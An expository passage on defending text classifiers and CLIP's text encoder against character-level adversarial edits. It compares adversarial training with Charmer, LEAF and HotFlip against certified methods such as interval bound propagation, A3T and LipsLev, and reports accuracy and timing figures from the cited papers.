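Charmer is slow to use in training. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) wanted to train the text half of CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into vectors so that matching pairs are close together. Image generators and search systems use these vectors, so a typo in a caption can produce the wrong picture.

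LEAF simplifies both steps of Charmer. It tries a space at each of 50 random positions, keeps the position with the highest loss, then tries 50 random characters there. This takes 100 runs of the model per text, whatever the text's length. The number of runs Charmer needs depends on the length, which makes it awkward to process texts in batches.

For a text of 100 characters and an alphabet of 70, one altered text requires roughly this much computation:

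| Inner adversary, one edit | Runs of the model |
| --- | --- |
| HotFlip | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| LEAF, 50 positions and 50 characters | 100 forward |
| Charmer, 20 places | 1,600 forward |
| Every insertion, deletion and flip | 14,000 forward |

Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured the actual running time on a small version of CLIP and its robustness after one pass of training. They tested its accuracy on AG News under Charmer attacks limited to one edit. CLIP had not been trained on these news topics.

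| Attack in training | Time per batch of 128 texts | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under Charmer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charmer, 20 places | 118.19 s | 76.70% | 60.17% |
| Charmer, 1 place | 15.17 s | 76.37% | 60.20% |
| LEAF, 50 | 3.23 s | 76.63% | 59.80% |
| LEAF, 20 | 1.83 s | 76.87% | 58.30% |

The full training used 80,000 captions and 30 passes through them, or 18,750 batches. At the speeds in the table, the attacks alone would take about 17 hours with LEAF and 26 days with the full Charmer. (The final models were larger than the one in the timing test, so the real times would be longer.)

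The differences in robustness are surprisingly small. Charmer with one place trains a model as robust as Charmer with 20, and LEAF's random sampling lowers robustness by less than two points. The inner adversary apparently doesn't need to find the worst edit for each text, as long as it regularly finds bad ones. This seems to conflict with the SST results, where trying every edit was much better than HotFlip. However, LEAF and Charmer both measure the loss of the edits they choose between, while HotFlip only estimates it. LEAF also samples new positions for each text on every pass, so it may later find a harmful edit that it missed before. HotFlip may keep missing the same kind of edit because its estimate is systematically wrong.

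On a larger version of CLIP, training on completely random edits raised accuracy under attack by 9.9 points, about half the 18.7-point gain from the search with 50 positions and 50 characters. Random flips had achieved almost nothing for the original news classifier, but its attacker could make up to 20 flips in a 200-character text.

The training objective is related to TRADES in that it needs no correct label for the altered text:

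$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{S_i'} \big\lVert f_{\text{CLIP}}(S_i) - f_\theta(S_i') \big\rVert_2^2$$

The original encoder $f_{\text{CLIP}}$ stays fixed, and its vector for the clean caption is the target. The new encoder $f_\theta$ learns to produce nearly the same vector for the altered caption. Since the vectors for clean text hardly change, a system built on the original encoder can use the new one without retraining.

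For this to work, the altered caption must keep its meaning. A single edit can turn "cat" into "car", and a model that learns to give both the same vector will confuse the two objects. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore ruled out edits that create new English words, much as HotFlip does. Without this rule, CLIP's accuracy at recognising images fell from 74.7% to 65.5%. With it, the drop was much smaller, and the final model scored 72.6%. HotFlip's rule helps keep attacks fair, and here a similar rule also clearly affects the quality of the trained model.

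The final model's accuracy on AG News under a one-edit attack rose from 44.5% to 63.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 78.7% to 78.0%. Two larger versions improved by 13 to 16 points. Training used one edit per caption, but the model also outperformed the undefended one against two to five edits.

In an image search test, the attack changed two characters in each query to move its vector toward an unrelated phrase. The share of queries for which the right image came first fell from 49.1% to 30.7% with the ordinary model, and from 48.7% to 40.2% with the model trained for robustness to both image and text changes. On the largest model in the test, however, this training reduced performance on unaltered queries from 60.6% to 56.0%.

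Another experiment provides indirect evidence against gradient masking. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used a gradient-based search to reconstruct captions from their vectors, and recovered 46.4% of the words with the robust model and 34.4% with the ordinary one. If the training had distorted the gradients, the search should have recovered fewer words with the robust model. The search replaced tokens rather than characters and had a different goal from an attack, but the result is consistent with the idea that training against an inner adversary that doesn't use gradients does little to encourage distorted gradients.

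The test is again the main weakness, because Charmer and LEAF choose edits in much the same way and so could miss the same harmful ones. Both use a space to find the position to edit, then search over characters.

### Interval bound propagation

Every search gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Huang and colleagues trained on an upper bound $\bar L$ instead:

$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \;\le\; \bar L(\theta, x, y)$$

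If training makes the bound $\bar L$ small enough for a text, no permitted edit can change the model's prediction. Huang and colleagues compute $\bar L$ with interval bound propagation, a method from image classification that follows a range of possible values through the network instead of a single value.

#### Enclosing the edits

The method starts with a region that contains all permitted texts. A box that sets a lower and an upper limit for each number in the input would be a simple choice, but if any character may change, the box must allow a change at every position. It then also contains texts in which every character has changed at once, and hardly any classifier could get all of those right.

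Huang and colleagues use a tighter shape, a simplex, whose corners are the original text and stretched versions of its single flips. Let $x$ be the sequence of character embeddings and $p_m$ the same sequence after flip $m$. If the attacker may make up to $\delta$ flips, each corner is

$$z_m = x + \delta\,(p_m - x)$$

With two flips at different positions, the altered text is halfway between two of these corners:

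$$x + (p_1 - x) + (p_2 - x) = \tfrac12 z_1 + \tfrac12 z_2$$

The region between the corners therefore includes every pair of flips, even though the method lists only single flips. The same argument works for three flips, with a weight of one third for each corner. A review with 205 characters that can change has 206 corners, but more than 1.4 million texts with up to three flips. The region also contains many points that are not texts, so the bound is looser but still valid.

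#### Carrying the bounds through the network

The first layer of these networks multiplies its input by weights and then applies a function that never decreases, so each unit's smallest and largest outputs over the whole region occur at corners. The method runs the first layer on every corner and records these two values for each unit.

From the second layer on, each unit has only a range. If the inputs to a layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$ lie between $l$ and $u$, its outputs lie between

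$$W^{+} l + W^{-} u + b \qquad\text{and}\qquad W^{+} u + W^{-} l + b$$

where $W^{+}$ contains the positive weights and $W^{-}$ the negative ones. To get the largest output, the formula uses the highest value of each input with a positive weight and the lowest value of each input with a negative one.

These ranges can be much too wide because they don't account for how the units depend on each other. Suppose one unit lies between 1 and 3 and another between 0 and 2, and the next layer subtracts the second from the first. The formula gives a range from −1 to 3. But if both units depend on the same characters, so that the first is always 1 higher than the second, the true result is always 1. These errors tend to grow with every layer, so Huang and colleagues expect looser bounds in deeper networks.

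#### Training on the worst scores

At the end, each label has a range of possible scores, called logits. The worst combination gives the correct label its lowest score and every other label its highest. If the correct label still has the highest score, no permitted edit can change the prediction. Suppose the score for "positive" lies between 1.0 and 3.0 and the score for "negative" between −0.5 and 0.8. The prediction for a positive review is then guaranteed, since 1.0 is higher than 0.8. If the upper limit for "negative" were 1.4, the method couldn't guarantee the prediction, even though there might be no permitted edit that changes it.

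Training mixes the ordinary loss with the loss at these worst scores:

$$\kappa\, \ell(z, y) + (1-\kappa)\, \ell(\hat z, y)$$

where $z$ holds the scores for the original text, $\hat z$ the worst scores and $\ell$ is the usual classification loss. The weight $\kappa$ starts at 1 and falls to 0.25, so the model first learns the task and then learns to keep its ranges narrow. All these steps are differentiable, so ordinary training methods can lower the bound directly.

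#### Results

With up to three keyboard flips on SST, the resulting classifier has a clean accuracy of 74.2% and an exhaustive accuracy of 73.1%, compared with 25.8% after HotFlip training. With up to two flips on AG News, its clean accuracy is 87.6% and its exhaustive accuracy is 87.1%, compared with 81.6% after HotFlip training.

Clean accuracy is 5.6 points lower than after ordinary training on SST and 1.9 points lower on AG News. For most uses of a sentiment classifier, that loss would be too large if the only benefit were protection against typos. If an attacker is likely, the tradeoff looks very good, because only about 1% of the test texts are classified correctly at first but incorrectly after some permitted flip.

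Accuracy under the HotFlip attack equals exhaustive accuracy to within rounding, at 73.1% on SST and 87.1% on AG News. HotFlip training, by contrast, had widened the gap between the two on SST.

Training on bounds helps much less where search already works well. With synonym replacements on SST, it gave an exhaustive accuracy of 76.5%, compared with 74.6% for HotFlip training, but its clean accuracy was 3.3 points lower.

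Each character could change to only one neighbouring key, which may help. The first layer can learn to respond almost identically to a character and its replacement, which would keep the ranges narrow from the start. This would be harder if any character could replace any other.

The bounds also provide a quick way to test, after training, whether a prediction is guaranteed not to change under the allowed flips. Once the first layer has processed the corners, computing the upper and lower limits through the remaining layers takes about as much work as running the model twice, regardless of how many flips the attacker may make. But the test works well only for models trained on the bounds. For other models, the ranges are so wide that the method can guarantee very few predictions, even among those that are safe.

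One cause is that a permitted replacement can have a very different embedding from the original, which makes the region large. Huang and colleagues tested this on the synonym task with embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms closer together. When one replacement was allowed, these embeddings raised the share of examples with a guarantee by up to 33.2% for a model with ordinary training.

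### Combining bounds with search

The simplex requires every altered text to have the same length as the original. An insertion or deletion moves all the later characters, so two such edits don't simply add up as two flips do. Zhang and colleagues' method, A3T, therefore uses search for swaps, deletions and insertions, and interval bounds for keyboard flips.

For each training text, A3T searches for the most harmful swap, deletion or insertion, either with HotFlip or by trying them all. It then computes the interval bound for all keyboard flips of the edited text and trains on the worst scores within that bound. If there are several edited texts, it uses the one with the highest bound. The resulting loss can be higher than the true worst-case loss because the bounds are loose, or lower because the search may have missed a worse edit. A low training loss therefore no longer guarantees that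 the model is robust to every allowed edit of that text.

On SST, improving the search mattered more than adding bounds. Adding bounds for the flips but keeping HotFlip for the other edits changed exhaustive accuracy, compared with plain HotFlip training, by +0.4 points for swaps, −5.1 for deletions and +11.3 for insertions. Trying every edit instead of using HotFlip then added another ten points or more in all three cases, if the printed figure for swaps is right.

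Swaps don't change the length of a text, so Zhang and colleagues could also train on bounds alone for swaps and flips:

| Training against swaps and flips | SST clean | SST exhaustive | AG News exhaustive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bounds for flips, HotFlip for swaps | 73.6% | 35.2% | 86.4% |
| Bounds for flips, every swap tried | 70.2% | 48.7% | 86.8% |
| Bounds for both | 58.8% | 47.0% | 86.9% |

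On AG News, all three methods work about equally well. On SST, bounds alone lower clean accuracy to 58.8%, not far above the 50% or so that a program with a fixed answer would get. (The paper describes the 47.0% as much lower than the exhaustive accuracy of both combined methods, which doesn't match its own table.)

In the earlier result for flips alone, Huang and colleagues reached an exhaustive accuracy of 73.1% against three keyboard flips. The same kind of network reached only 47.0% against one flip and one swap, even though this involved fewer edits in total.

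There are two plausible reasons. First, a keyboard flip always turns a given letter into the same neighbour, but a swap can replace it with whatever letter comes next in the word. To keep its ranges narrow, the network would have to respond in nearly the same way to almost any letter. Second, the simplex scales up each edit by the total number of edits allowed, so with one swap and one flip it includes texts with two swaps or two flips, which the attacker isn't allowed to make.

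This problem probably doesn't arise on AG News because the attacker could change only the first 35 characters, so the rest of the text has no uncertainty.

The user of A3T also has to decide which edits to search and which to bound. The bounds require a first layer that only multiplies and adds before its activation function, so the method doesn't apply to recurrent networks like the original HotFlip classifier.

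### Certificates for insertions and deletions

In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025), Abad Rocamora and colleagues obtained guarantees that cover insertions, deletions and flips together. They limit how much any single edit can change the network's output, instead of following all possible texts through the network.

Let $g(S)$ be the score of the correct label minus the score of a rival label for the text $S$. Suppose there is a number $G$, called a Lipschitz constant, such that for all texts

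$$|g(S) - g(S')| \;\le\; G \cdot d_{\text{Lev}}(S, S')$$

where $d_{\text{Lev}}$ is the Levenshtein distance. Each edit can then reduce the lead of the correct label by at most $G$. With a lead of 2.7 and $G = 1$, two edits can never change the prediction, and three might. The number of edits with a guarantee is $g(S)/G$, rounded down, for the rival with the smallest result. Computing it takes only one run of the model.

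The difficulty is finding a small enough $G$. After the first layer, the network no longer processes characters, so the researchers generalise edit distance to sequences of vectors. Replacing one vector with another adds the distance between them to the total, and inserting or deleting a vector adds its length. For each layer, they calculate the largest factor by which it can increase this distance, then multiply these factors to get $G$.

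The product assumes the worst case in every layer at once, so it can be very large. A network with ordinary training on SST reached 87.2% clean accuracy on held-out data, but its constant was 129 and it had no guarantees for any text. Adding a penalty for large constants didn't help much, because the networks either stayed impossible to certify or gave almost the same answer for every text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead divide each layer's output by that layer's factor during training, which keeps the constant at 1 or below. This method, called LipsLev, made guarantees possible but lowered clean accuracy on the held-out SST data to about 66%.

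The table gives test results for one-layer convolutional networks. For each dataset, it uses the vector norm that gave the most guarantees for one edit. Certified accuracy is the share of texts whose prediction is correct and guaranteed by LipsLev.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Exhaustive, 1 edit | Certified, 1 edit | Certified, 2 edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AG News | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
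| SST | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| IMDB film reviews | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 5.9% |
| Long news articles | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% |

LipsLev can guarantee robustness to one edit for slightly more than 60% of the AG News texts that are actually robust to it, and for about 40% of such texts in SST. For two edits, it can guarantee robustness for almost none of the SST texts, even though 26.1% of them withstand Charmer's attack. The guarantees for two edits are strong only on the long news articles, and that test used just 50 articles.

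Speed is the main advantage. By the paper's own timings, a certificate takes between about 900 and 140,000 times less time than trying every single edit. (The text claims four to seven orders of magnitude, which is more than the timings support.)

Interval bounds do poorly on this task. Abad Rocamora and colleagues adapted them to insertions and deletions, but only for a single edit. The adapted method has to run the early layers on every edited text, so it takes slightly longer than the exhaustive test, which gives the exact answer. The adapted bounds gave more guarantees than LipsLev on SST (33.9%) and IMDB (61.5%), but fewer on AG News. Training on them would be impractical, because every step would have to process all the edited versions of each text.

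Other researchers have certified models against insertions and deletions by combining predictions on many randomly altered copies of a text. This requires many runs of the model, and the guarantees hold only with high probability. LipsLev's guarantees are certain and require a single run.

Neither interval bounds nor Lipschitz constants yet work for the models most people use. A standard Transformer has no finite Lipschitz constant, so researchers would have to change its architecture or compute a separate bound around each text. They have done both for images, where inputs have a fixed size, but neither approach extends obviously to edits that change a text's length. One changed character can also replace several tokens, so a bound would have to cover every way the tokenizer might split the text.
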